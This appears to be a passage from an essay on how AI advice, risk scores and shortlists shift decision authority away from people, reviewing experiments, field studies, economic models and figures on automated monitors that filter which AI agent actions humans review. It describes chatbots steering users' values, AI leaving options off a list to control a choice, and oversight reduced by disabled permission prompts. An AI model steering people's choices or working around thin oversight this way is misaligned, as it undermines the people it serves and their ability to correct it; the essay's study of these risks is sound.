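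The loss of understanding is a good reason to demand arguments from an AI instead of bare verdicts, but not a good reason to refuse its help when refusing would harm someone else. If a doctor must decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator, a wrong choice harms a patient far more than working it out alone benefits the doctor.

### Choosing for oneself and choosing for others

In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) rejects the idea that we should make personal decisions ourselves and leave impersonal ones to AI. He argues that if there were a correct answer about which job is ideal for you, it would be absurd to ignore it just because the decision affects you personally.

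That AI might judge values better is a good reason to listen to its answer, but it doesn't follow that someone else may impose that answer. Tasioulas thinks a good life consists largely in engaging successfully with worthwhile pursuits. A government could make everyone content by putting a happiness drug in the water supply, but nobody would have achieved anything. Likewise, if an AI placed a woman in her ideal job, she would not have chosen it, and her life would be a little less her own. If she instead asked the AI, thought about its answer and took the job, the choice would still be hers. She may also reject the advice, and if she is wrong, she will usually bear most of the consequences.

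A councillor can't justify overriding better advice by appealing to her own independence, because her decision affects other people's homes. The reasons for leaving the decision to her are that residents elected her and can question her or vote her out. Tasioulas adds that taking part in collective decisions affirms people's standing as free and equal citizens. These reasons apply much less to a hospital committee that allocates kidneys in private and answers to nobody. The patients have no say in the committee's values, so they lose little if a machine sets those values instead, unless the machine judges worse.

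The two cases also differ in whether the person deciding owes others an explanation. A patient can turn down a treatment without giving one, but a councillor who rejects the AI's argument for putting more weight on safety owes one to the people whose houses will flood.

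## How does machine analysis change the judgement of the person who decides?

A machine's analysis can change how much weight a person gives each consideration and can lead her to accept a mistake she could have caught. Experiments have produced both effects, often without the participants noticing. But people who received risk scores in real courts and child-welfare offices mostly kept to their own judgement, and some of them corrected the machine.

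### A change in what people weigh

As Dewey argued, a council may have a good reason to change its weights when it learns what its aims would require. But suppose the council's weight on safety drifts from 0.5 to 0.6 only because an AI's report emphasizes flood risk. The sea wall would then move ahead of river restoration in the ranking, although nobody had learned anything new about either plan.

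This kind of drift is hard to detect because estimates also change decisions by giving people new information. If judges jail more people after seeing a risk score, they may have learned that the defendants are more dangerous than they thought, or they may have started to care more about danger. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes an experiment designed to tell these explanations apart.

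They recruited 2,140 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About half considered whether to hold defendants in jail until trial, and the rest considered whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Both decisions require weighing a risk against another goal. A court wants defendants to return for trial and commit no crimes in the meantime, but it also has to protect the liberty of people who may be innocent. A government lender wants to be repaid, but it offers these loans to help people who can't get affordable ones from a bank.

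Green and Chen divided the participants in each setting into four groups rather than ask each participant for both a risk estimate and a decision. They reasoned that anyone who had just estimated a risk would have risk in mind when deciding, with or without the machine.

| | Without the machine's risk score | With the machine's risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Group that estimated risk | How risky each case seems | How risky it seems after seeing the score |
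| Group that decided | How often people say no to each case | How often they say no after seeing the score |

The researchers used the average estimate in each column to represent what its deciders believed, so that they could compare decisions about cases that seemed equally risky. If the score changed only people's estimates, those decisions should have been the same with and without the score.

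Participants who saw the score made different decisions from those who didn't, even when they perceived the same risk. When a loan applicant seemed to have a 30% chance of defaulting, participants without the score rejected the application 8.7% of the time, and those with it did so 18.8% of the time. In the court setting, the score made people respond more strongly to differences in risk. They became 6.3 percentage points less likely to jail a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, but 8.7 points more likely to jail one with a perceived risk of 60%.

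The score made people's estimates more accurate. In the loan setting, it lowered the average estimate of an applicant's risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led to more loans. Green and Chen simulated what would have happened if only the estimates had changed, and the rejection rate fell from 22.2% to 14.9%. When they added the change in the weight people gave to risk, the rate rose to 23.2%. That change cut approvals by 8.3 percentage points, which more than offset what applicants would have gained from the better estimates.

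The court results were more mixed. In the simulations, the change in weight lowered the detention rate by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Not everyone would accept that exchange. Green and Chen object that in a real court it would amount to a change of policy that nobody had debated or chosen.

The participants didn't seem to know that their weights had changed. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't, even though they had given risk more weight. Dewey's account does not cover a change like this, because people who revise an aim after learning what they must give up for it can say why they revised it.

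The participants were not judges or loan officers, and nobody went to jail or lost a loan because of their decisions. Green and Chen accept that professional knowledge and identity affect how people respond to risk scores, but argue that judges share many of the biases of lay people. They cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. A risk score made those judges more likely to imprison a poorer defendant and less likely to imprison a richer one. The experiment shows a score can affect judges, but it can't show whether the score changed the weight they gave to different considerations or only their estimates of risk.

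### Advice that argues about values

Unlike a risk score, a chatbot's answer can include an argument about what matters. In an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Each participant first read an answer from ChatGPT, which contained an argument either for or against the sacrifice. Participants' judgements tended to follow the answer they had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. Most said they would have judged the same way without the advice.

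Those participants read a single answer about an imaginary case. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, which employed two of the four researchers. They used software to rate the conversations so that nobody had to read private messages.

They looked for three ways in which a conversation might work against the user, and illustrated them with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might falsely convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into thinking that the local economy matters more than the forest, when on reflection she thinks the opposite. Or it might write a public comment for her that does not express her view. Only the second changes her priorities, but any of the three could put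 her name behind a project she would otherwise have opposed.

Severe risks of this kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They were more common when people asked about their relationships and other personal matters. In some of these conversations, Claude called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without helping them work out what mattered to them. Some people sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

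The low overall rate is less reassuring for a council than it looks, because many questions to a chatbot involve no value judgement, while nearly all of a council's questions would. On the other hand, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could not see what users valued or did afterwards. In conversations on which users had given feedback, signs of moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the change was in Claude, in its users, or only in which users chose to give feedback.

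Users were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to the conversations with moderate or severe risks. This makes asking people whether the advice helped them a weaker safeguard. It also means that training an AI to win approval may teach it to make people's value judgements for them. Some users may want to defer, and Sharma and colleagues treat deference as a problem when it leads people to judgements or actions that conflict with their own values, but not as harmful in itself.

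AI can also change people's minds when it is used to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and debaters from world championships, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

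The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply and how quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

An AI that evaluates flood plans can persuade councillors through the information it gives them, without arguing for a plan. Being persuaded by information is often good, but the AI might lean towards the sea wall because of how its developers trained it, and give the councillors twenty true facts in favour of the wall and three in favour of river restoration. They could check every fact, find no error, and still misjudge how the plans compare. A councillor who prefers the river plan would have to find the missing facts herself, and she can't work as fast as the AI.

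### Missing the machine's mistakes

Sometimes people's values stay the same but they follow a machine that is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, and they distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example if a council ignores a resident's report of a cracked dam that the AI has not flagged. In an error of commission, people act on the machine's advice, for example if the council evacuates the town because the AI recommends it, although the river gauge shows the water falling.

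*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale. They believed they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
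|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the experimenters made up the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong.

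An AI can also start out reliable and then fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice. The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. All of them read that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but the researchers had set its answers so that 90% were right in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the ten after that, and none in the last ten.

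The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI's answer was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants must have given the same answer as the AI about 42% of the time. They would have made some of those mistakes without it. But half of the group also classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly, so the sounds had not become noticeably harder for them.

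After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed. This was despite an extra clue in the last block, where the picture on the screen came from a different recording than the sound.

Schlicker and colleagues expected people who judged first to resist the AI better, but they did no better overall. In the last block, they were right only 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The people who judged first began to lose confidence in their own classifications before they lost trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system. The experiment was small and used only recordings, with no patient in the room, so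 it doesn't prove that judging first is useless elsewhere.

In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, so participants would have scored nine points higher if they had accepted all its answers. In a decision with two possible answers, an override either corrects a mistake or introduces one. If an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a doctor overrides it in 15, correcting 3 mistakes and introducing 12, the number of right answers falls to 81. Overrides improve the result only if more than half of them are right, and this gets harder as the AI gets better.

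In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. People working with AI did better on average than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Where people were better than the AI, combining the two tended to help. The experiments dated from before mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about today's chatbots, but the heart-sound experiment suggests that the difficulty remains. As its AI failed, participants did better than the AI but worse than they would have done alone.

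A chatbot can also make people surer of a wrong answer. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In experiments they reported in 2026, people could consult a chatbot while solving reasoning puzzles, and the researchers had secretly made it give wrong answers to some of the puzzles. People with the chatbot did better than people without it when it was right and worse when it was wrong. They also felt more confident, even when they had accepted its wrong answers.

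### Workers who kept their own judgement

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how people treat a faulty program at work. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a program gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20 and flagged the most serious ones. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged report. The county later discovered that a fault had made the program show some wrong scores.

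In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used the fault to test whether the workers had followed the scores blindly. The workers had paid attention to the program. After it arrived, the share of reports they investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that a correct score would have flagged, and fell from 61% to 49% among the others.

But when the program showed a score that was too low, workers were more likely to investigate than when it showed the correct score for a similar case. Investigators also more often offered those families services or reopened an old case, which suggests that the workers had noticed danger that the score did not reflect. There was weaker evidence that workers investigated too many reports when the program wrongly displayed a flag, since only 41 reports had that problem. The need for a supervisor's approval may also have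 influenced the workers as much as the score did.

The workers also kept the program from widening a racial gap. After they began using it, they investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports, the same 9-point gap as before. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen them by score alone, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points.

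Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the fault did not affect reports at random, so the affected reports may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers checked what happened after each investigation partly for this reason. The evidence is still fairly strong that these workers did not simply follow the score.

Child-welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado, resisted a similar score much more firmly. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports. For a random subset of the reports, the team saw a score from 1 to 20 after its discussion and before making a final decision. The researchers found no significant link between the scores and the decisions, and only two cases in which a high score changed a team's mind.

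In the transcripts, the teams accepted a score without question when it matched their decision. They ignored scores near the middle of the scale. One worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score conflicted with their decision, they looked for a flaw in it. For example, they dismissed one report with a score of 19 because its concerns about drug or alcohol use were in the past and the department had already investigated them.

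Some of those objections were good, since the program had no information about the current report. But a team that questions a score only when it disagrees can't learn much from it. The study also doesn't show whether the teams' decisions were right. The screen showed the percentage of children at each score who were later taken from their homes, from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20. The teams could have agreed on the percentage at which the risk was high enough to investigate, but the transcripts contain no sign that they did.

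### The judge in Dane County

Courts provide a more direct test of whether scores improve decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether people who had just been arrested could go free before trial without paying bail. In even-numbered cases, but not odd-numbered ones, the judge received scores for the risk that the person would miss a court date or commit a new crime. In early results from 1,891 cases, the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

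The scores came with a recommendation to release the person on a signed promise or require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared these recommendations with the judge's decisions. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it in about 30% of cases. When the judge saw it, the decision matched it about 5.6 percentage points more often but was no more accurate.

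Accuracy was hard to measure because when a judge demands bail, nobody learns what would have happened without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues got around this by using the random assignment of scores to cases. Defendants whose cases came with scores were like those whose cases didn't, so the researchers could calculate the difference in error rates between the two groups without knowing either rate exactly.

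They also calculated that the recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, largely because the court would have demanded bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model did worse than the judge too. Following the machine more closely would therefore have made these decisions less accurate. In Vaccaro's experiments, people who were better than the machine usually gained from its help, but this judge did not.

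The trial took place in one county, but its result is consistent with other research on courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### When people can correct the machine

The experiments and the field studies are easier to reconcile when we look at what people knew besides the machine's answer.

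| Who decided | What they had besides the machine's answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | The mammogram | Accuracy collapsed when the suggestion was wrong |
| Doctors and medical students | The heart recording and a few facts about the patient | Accuracy fell from 81% to 58% as the AI failed |
| Allegheny hotline workers | The phone call and the county's records | They investigated more often when the score was too low |
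| Douglas County teams | The report, the family's history and local knowledge | They changed two decisions |
| The Dane County judge | The police account and what the lawyers said | The judge agreed slightly more often, with no gain in accuracy |

It's much easier to overrule a machine when you know what it has missed. The radiologists had evidence of their own, but as far as they knew, it was the same evidence the AI had used. If they disagreed with the AI, either they or the AI had misread the image, and the AI had a good record. A hotline worker who disagreed with a score might have another explanation, because she had heard the caller describe an injury that the score didn't include.

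Fogliato and colleagues also point out that the hotline workers could look up the original records, had time to inspect them, and in many cases had learned the job before the program arrived. The study can't show which of these mattered most. People who have always worked with a score may not know how to read the records without it.

Expertise and time don't explain everything. Experience reduced the radiologists' errors by much less than one would hope, and it made no clear difference in the heart-sound experiment. Participants in that experiment had plenty of time to catch mistakes, since they could replay each recording as often as they liked. It is also unclear why judging first failed to protect them when the Douglas County teams held so firmly to their first decisions. The teams may have held firm because they had given each other reasons during a discussion, while a doctor who only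 clicks "abnormal" hasn't given any reasons to defend.

This suggests that the flood council will catch mistakes in some estimates more easily than in others. The councillors know the town, so they may well notice if the AI overlooks a street where neighbours look after each other. Few of them could tell if it misjudged how high the river would rise, because most of what they know about that comes from the AI. If the safety and community scores were each off by ten points, the council might correct only the community score.

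The field studies also involved simple machines. The score in Dane County combined nine facts about a person's age and criminal record, and none of the scores could answer an objection, as a chatbot can. If the teams in Colorado had told a chatbot that it had left out a recent divorce, it might have taken the divorce into account and still argued for an investigation. The teams might have decided better, or they might have given in to a fluent argument for a bad decision. The fact that they resisted a number on a dial is not good evidence about which would have happened.

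People who can correct a machine's mistakes may still let it change how much weight they give to different considerations. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the program in Allegheny may have led workers to pay more attention to signs of past trouble in a family's records, citing Green and Chen's experiment in support. Eiermann and colleagues mention suggestive evidence from the wider trial in Colorado that workers who saw scores investigated slightly more of the high-risk reports, possibly because they had become more afraid of missing a child in danger. Better information about risk could also explain both changes. To rule that out, researchers would have to do in a real office what Green and Chen did online, comparing how workers treat families they consider equally risky with and without the score.

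## How much has been decided before the person chooses?

A person can make the final choice and still have little influence on the outcome if somebody or something else has decided which options she sees. Suppose the flood council puts a weight of 0.5 on safety. If it saw all three plans, it would choose river restoration, which scores 70. But if the AI leaves river restoration off the shortlist (the few options left after a machine has searched and filtered them), the council will choose the sea wall, which scores 65. Nobody has overruled the councillors or changed what they care about, and they may never learn that there was a plan they would have preferred.

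### Leaving a plan off the list

Whoever prepares the list can gain a lot of control by dropping one plan. With all three plans listed, the sea wall wins only if the weight on safety is between 0.57 and 0.80. Without river restoration, the wall wins at every weight below 0.80. Even councillors who cared almost only about community would vote for it, because the only alternative would be to move the town.

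Political scientists use the term "agenda control" for the power to decide what a group votes on. This power can be even stronger when the members disagree. Suppose four councillors give safety a weight of 0.5, two give it 0.7 and three give it 0.9, and each votes for the listed plan that scores highest under her own weight.

| Plans on the list | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| All three | River restoration 4, relocation 3, sea wall 2 | River restoration |
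| Relocation left out | Sea wall 5, river restoration 4 | Sea wall |
| Sea wall left out | Relocation 5, river restoration 4 | Relocation |

All nine councillors have the same values in every row, yet whoever prepares the list can get any of the three plans adopted.

An AI could steer a council's choice without anyone intending it. If the councillors ask for "flood defences", the AI may search only for ways to hold back water and never consider relocation. If its designers tell it to discard plans that score below 70 for safety, which sounds prudent, river restoration is ruled out before anyone has discussed how much community matters. The AI also has to describe the remaining plans. It might report that the wall would keep nine homes in ten dry, or that it would leave one in ten to flood. Both descriptions are accurate, but the wall may seem more attractive in the first. The AI may then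 label one plan as recommended.

Councils have always depended on officials to do this work, and officials have blind spots and preferences too. If an AI searched more widely than officials could, a council might have better options to choose from than before, even though the council would see a much smaller share of the options searched.

### Counting the narrowing

A rough way to measure who did the narrowing is to count it in bits, where one bit cuts the number of possibilities in half. If the AI cuts 1,000 plans to 4 and the council picks one of those, then

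bits removed by the AI = log₂(1,000 ÷ 4) ≈ 8

bits removed by the council = log₂(4 ÷ 1) = 2

By this measure, the AI did about four-fifths of the narrowing before the council met.

Bits measure how much the options are narrowed, but not how much the narrowing matters. Suppose the 1,000 plans were 250 versions each of a sea wall, river restoration, relocation and raised houses. The AI could keep the best version of each, leaving the council to decide what kind of town to live in, or it could keep four sea walls of slightly different heights, leaving the council to decide only the height. In both cases, the AI removes 8 bits and the council removes 2.

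The calculation also assumes that the council is equally likely to choose any plan on the shortlist. If it accepted the AI's first choice 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, its decision would remove only about 0.24 bits on average. Accepting the first choice that often might mean that the councillors had stopped thinking, or that the AI was usually right. If the council had told the AI how to filter the plans, some of the AI's 8 bits would reflect the council's values.

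A more useful measure may be how much the council lost by its own standard. At a weight of 0.5, the council loses 5 points if the AI leaves out river restoration and none if it leaves out relocation. But someone can calculate this loss only if the AI keeps a record of the plans it dropped, and that record won't include plans the AI never generated.

### A recommendation that disappeared

Control can also shift when every option stays open and only the recommendation changes. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied such a case at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE officers decide whether to detain or release the migrants they arrest, and a computer tool recommends one or the other based on danger and the risk that the person will flee.

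Before 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. On that day ICE removed the release recommendation and cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so it recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers could still release people, but releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%.

Hausman estimated the effect of the change by looking for a jump in decisions at that date, a method called regression discontinuity in time. The people ICE arrested just before the change were probably much like those it arrested just after, so the tool is the most likely explanation for a sudden drop in releases. If policy had hardened gradually during 2017, releases would have declined gradually too. The method can't rule out another change on the same day, such as an instruction from management.

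Before the change, officers rejected the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. Afterwards they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, although the tool now made many more of them. In response, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

Officers seem to have treated the release recommendation as permission. They often chose not to release someone even when the tool recommended it, but few were willing to release someone without that recommendation. They may simply have avoided going against the tool, rather than come to weigh risk differently as participants in Green and Chen's experiment did.

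Hausman suggests that ICE officers followed detention recommendations so closely because they lacked independence. He knows of no setting in which judges almost always followed a tool's advice to detain. In one study of criminal courts, judges overrode more than half of the detention recommendations. Judges don't answer to a supervisor as ICE officers do, which may help explain why the judge in Dane County changed so few decisions after seeing risk scores. But independence may not be enough, since Hausman also cites research by Albright showing that changed recommendations can have large effects on bail decisions.

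ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores as well as its recommendations, and Hausman could not separate the effects of the two changes. He also lacked the data to see whether they affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others.

ICE had made a policy decision to detain more people and carried it out by changing its software. Evans and Koulish, the first researchers to obtain the tool's algorithm, had argued in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that political preferences drove its recommendations, which were supposed to reflect danger and flight risk. Hausman suggests that agencies should make such changes public, just as they should other policy changes.

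The tool was simple software, so the lesson concerns recommendations in general, not modern AI. A flood council could have the same problem with a consultant's report if its staff had grown used to approving whatever the consultant recommended.

### Formal and real authority

People with the right to refuse a proposal may have good reason not to use that right. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often little control over what it does. Aghion and Tirole explained this with a model that doesn't require anyone to be lazy or afraid.

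In the model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look identical at first. At least one is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Both study the projects, and each may or may not find out what they would bring. If the superior finds out, she picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his favourite, which is worth a fraction α of B to her on average. She approves it because she would otherwise have to do nothing. If E is the chance that she finds out and e is the chance that he does, then

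superior's expected payoff = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of her effort

Suppose the council is the superior and the AI is the subordinate. The council has a 20% chance of working out for itself which plan is best, and the AI has a 90% chance of finding the plan that best fits the goal it was built to pursue. The council's favourite plan is worth 100 points to the council, and the AI's is worth 70. The council really decides 20% of the time. The AI decides 72% of the time, when it has found its plan and the council hasn't. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and the town builds nothing. Ignoring the effort of evaluating the plans, the council can expect 0.2 × 100 + 0.72 × 70 = 70.4 points.

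If the council rejected every plan it couldn't judge for itself, it could expect only 20 points. It therefore has good reason to approve the AI's proposals, even though it knows the AI's goal differs from its own. In Aghion and Tirole's account, the subordinate may prefer a project because it helps his career or takes less work. An AI may prefer a plan because its developers trained it towards a goal that only partly fits the council's values.

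A better subordinate can improve the results while further reducing the superior's control. Suppose the AI improves until it always finds its best plan. The council then has less reason to study the plans itself, and works out the answer only 10% of the time. The council's expected payoff rises to 73 points, so it would be pleased with the arrangement if it judged only by results, but the AI now decides 90% of the time.

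The model also allows for shortlisting, because the subordinate chooses which findings to report. If he found three good projects, he could mention only the one he liked best. A superior who had learned nothing herself would not know there were others to ask about.

A superior in this position can still use her formal authority if the subordinate has evidence she can check. Aghion and Tirole give an example in which one project would do harm and the uninformed superior doesn't know which. She can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate proves that his proposal isn't the harmful one. Similarly, a council that couldn't tell which flood plan was best could reject any plan that came without measurements showing that it wouldn't flood the next town downstream. An outside engineer could verify the measurements. This would prevent a disaster but wouldn't guarantee the council the plan it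 would have liked most.

Aghion and Tirole show that rubber-stamping becomes more likely when a superior is overloaded or a decision is urgent. An AI can cause overload by producing proposals faster than people can review them. But Aghion and Tirole also note that supervising less can help, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to study the projects. The superior may therefore do better by giving him the right to decide. This is a weaker reason for giving that right to an AI, which doesn't need encouragement to do its work, though people who work with an AI may still need encouragement.

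### Giving the decision to a person or to AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to ask whether an organisation should give the right to decide to a human employee or an AI. The AI finds the organisation's best option with a fixed probability and without effort. The employee has to make an effort to learn about the options, and tries less hard if the AI will probably decide anyway. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

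The table works through a simple version of their model. Whoever has the right to decide does so if they know enough, and otherwise follows the other's proposal. To the organisation, its own favourite option is worth 100 points and the employee's favourite is worth 80. The employee benefits half as much from the organisation's favourite as from his own.

| Chance that the AI finds the best option | Chance that the employee learns enough: AI decides | Organisation's payoff: AI decides | Chance that the employee learns enough: employee decides | Organisation's payoff: employee decides |
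|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| 50% | 50% | 70 | 75% | 72.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 90.8 | 55% | 84.5 |

An AI that succeeds half the time leaves this organisation worse off than having no AI, because the employee makes less effort and the AI doesn't fully make up for it. In that case the employee should decide, because having that authority keeps him more alert. With an AI that succeeds 90% of the time, the organisation does better if the AI decides, even though the employee then contributes almost nothing.

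Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may do best with an AI that is less reliable than it could be. The organisation might even choose an AI biased towards options that employees dislike, so that they work harder to avoid having to accept the AI's proposals. A delivery company could perhaps try this with its drivers' routes, but a hospital could hardly justify giving doctors a worse AI to keep them attentive, because patients would suffer from the mistakes.

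These figures depend on how sharply people reduce their effort, which the model assumes rather than measures. The model also assumes that an AI that has studied the options knows which one the organisation would prefer. A council still working out how much safety matters has another reason to keep the decision, because it may learn what it values by deciding.

### Who decides when AI helps build AI

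Some of the most detailed figures on whether people or AI make decisions come from laboratories that use AI to develop AI. In *Atria Dawn*, Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026) analysed 769 task records from 56 people who worked on the Atria Dawn language model. People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope and 85.5% of decisions about methods or parameters. In 55.4% of decisions about methods or parameters, AI proposed an option and a person selected it. In another 9.2%, AI both proposed and selected the option.

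The researchers counted far fewer AI proposals for goals or scope (16.9%). Most of the agents' proposals were variations within a direction a researcher had already fixed. This roughly matches the recommended division of labour.

A record of who made the final choice measures formal authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest estimating real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, while allowing for the possibility that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to fail. In the Atria Dawn project, people rejected the AI's main output outright in only 1.0% of 627 tasks. But 56.5% of those outputs were substantively revised, usually by the AI after a person gave feedback, so people weren't simply approving everything. These figures don't show whether people would have chosen differently if they had seen options that the AI never proposed.

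AI also did more work per instruction. Among 22 of the participants, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 on 7 August 2026 to 28.5 on 4 September. An action can be trivial, so this doesn't mean that AI made two and a half times as many important decisions. Guo and colleagues interpret the increase as giving each human judgement more effect, but they warn that people can no longer closely inspect all the work behind a decision. They fear that people may become reviewers "who can only say 'yes'".

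Many of the researchers had also turned off the permission requests that would have interrupted long runs. Guo and colleagues say the limits on what the agents could do came from convenience, not from a deliberate decision about authority.

All of this evidence comes from one project and from people describing their own part in it. Participants who remembered choosing a method may not have noticed how much the AI's proposal had shaped their choice.

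According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

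These figures are also self-reported, and they measure how much of the work AI does, not who chooses the direction of that work. A person who writes a one-line instruction may have settled the most important question or left it to the AI. The scale counts both cases as "leads" if the AI does most of the task and a person supervises.

Anthropic also uses automated systems to select which of the agents' actions people will look at. About 30,000 agents ran on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system reviews what the agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person.

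When an AI flags 50 of 100,000 transcripts a week for human review, it selects about one in 2,000, which is about 11 bits of narrowing before a person reads any. Nobody could read that many transcripts carefully, so some filtering is unavoidable. But the reviewers can only correct problems that the AI ranks highly enough to show them.

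## What happens when the machine works faster than people can review?

When a machine makes decisions faster than people can follow, people end up checking a small sample of them or approving most with barely a look. Both already happen with AI agents. Insurers have rejected claims at a rate of seconds per claim, and disputed reports describe something similar in war. This need not happen to every important decision, because many can wait for human review, although waiting is hard to defend when a rival doesn't wait.

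### Bainbridge's control rooms

Wiener warned that people might understand a fast machine too late to correct it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why having someone watch the machine doesn't solve the problem. She wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over most of the control and operators watched for trouble.

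If people can fully specify how to make a decision, a computer can make it faster than an operator, using more dimensions and more exact criteria. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear whose decision should count when the two disagree. Bainbridge called the operator's monitoring task impossible.

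Operators also lose the skill to take over. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long period of only monitoring, he may overcorrect and make it oscillate. Because he takes over only when something has gone wrong, the task requires more skill than usual at a time when he is less skilled. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

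Even highly motivated people lose attention within about half an hour when watching for a rare event. Making them keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect the event instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.

Bainbridge's operators are worse off than the flood council in one respect, because they have to judge whether the computer has made a technical mistake. A councillor who can't check the river model can still say that emptying the old quarter is unacceptable. Judging results is a reasonable way to apply values, provided the councillor sees the result in time to change it.

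Bainbridge concluded that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that people can follow, even when this is less efficient. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

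### How much one person can check

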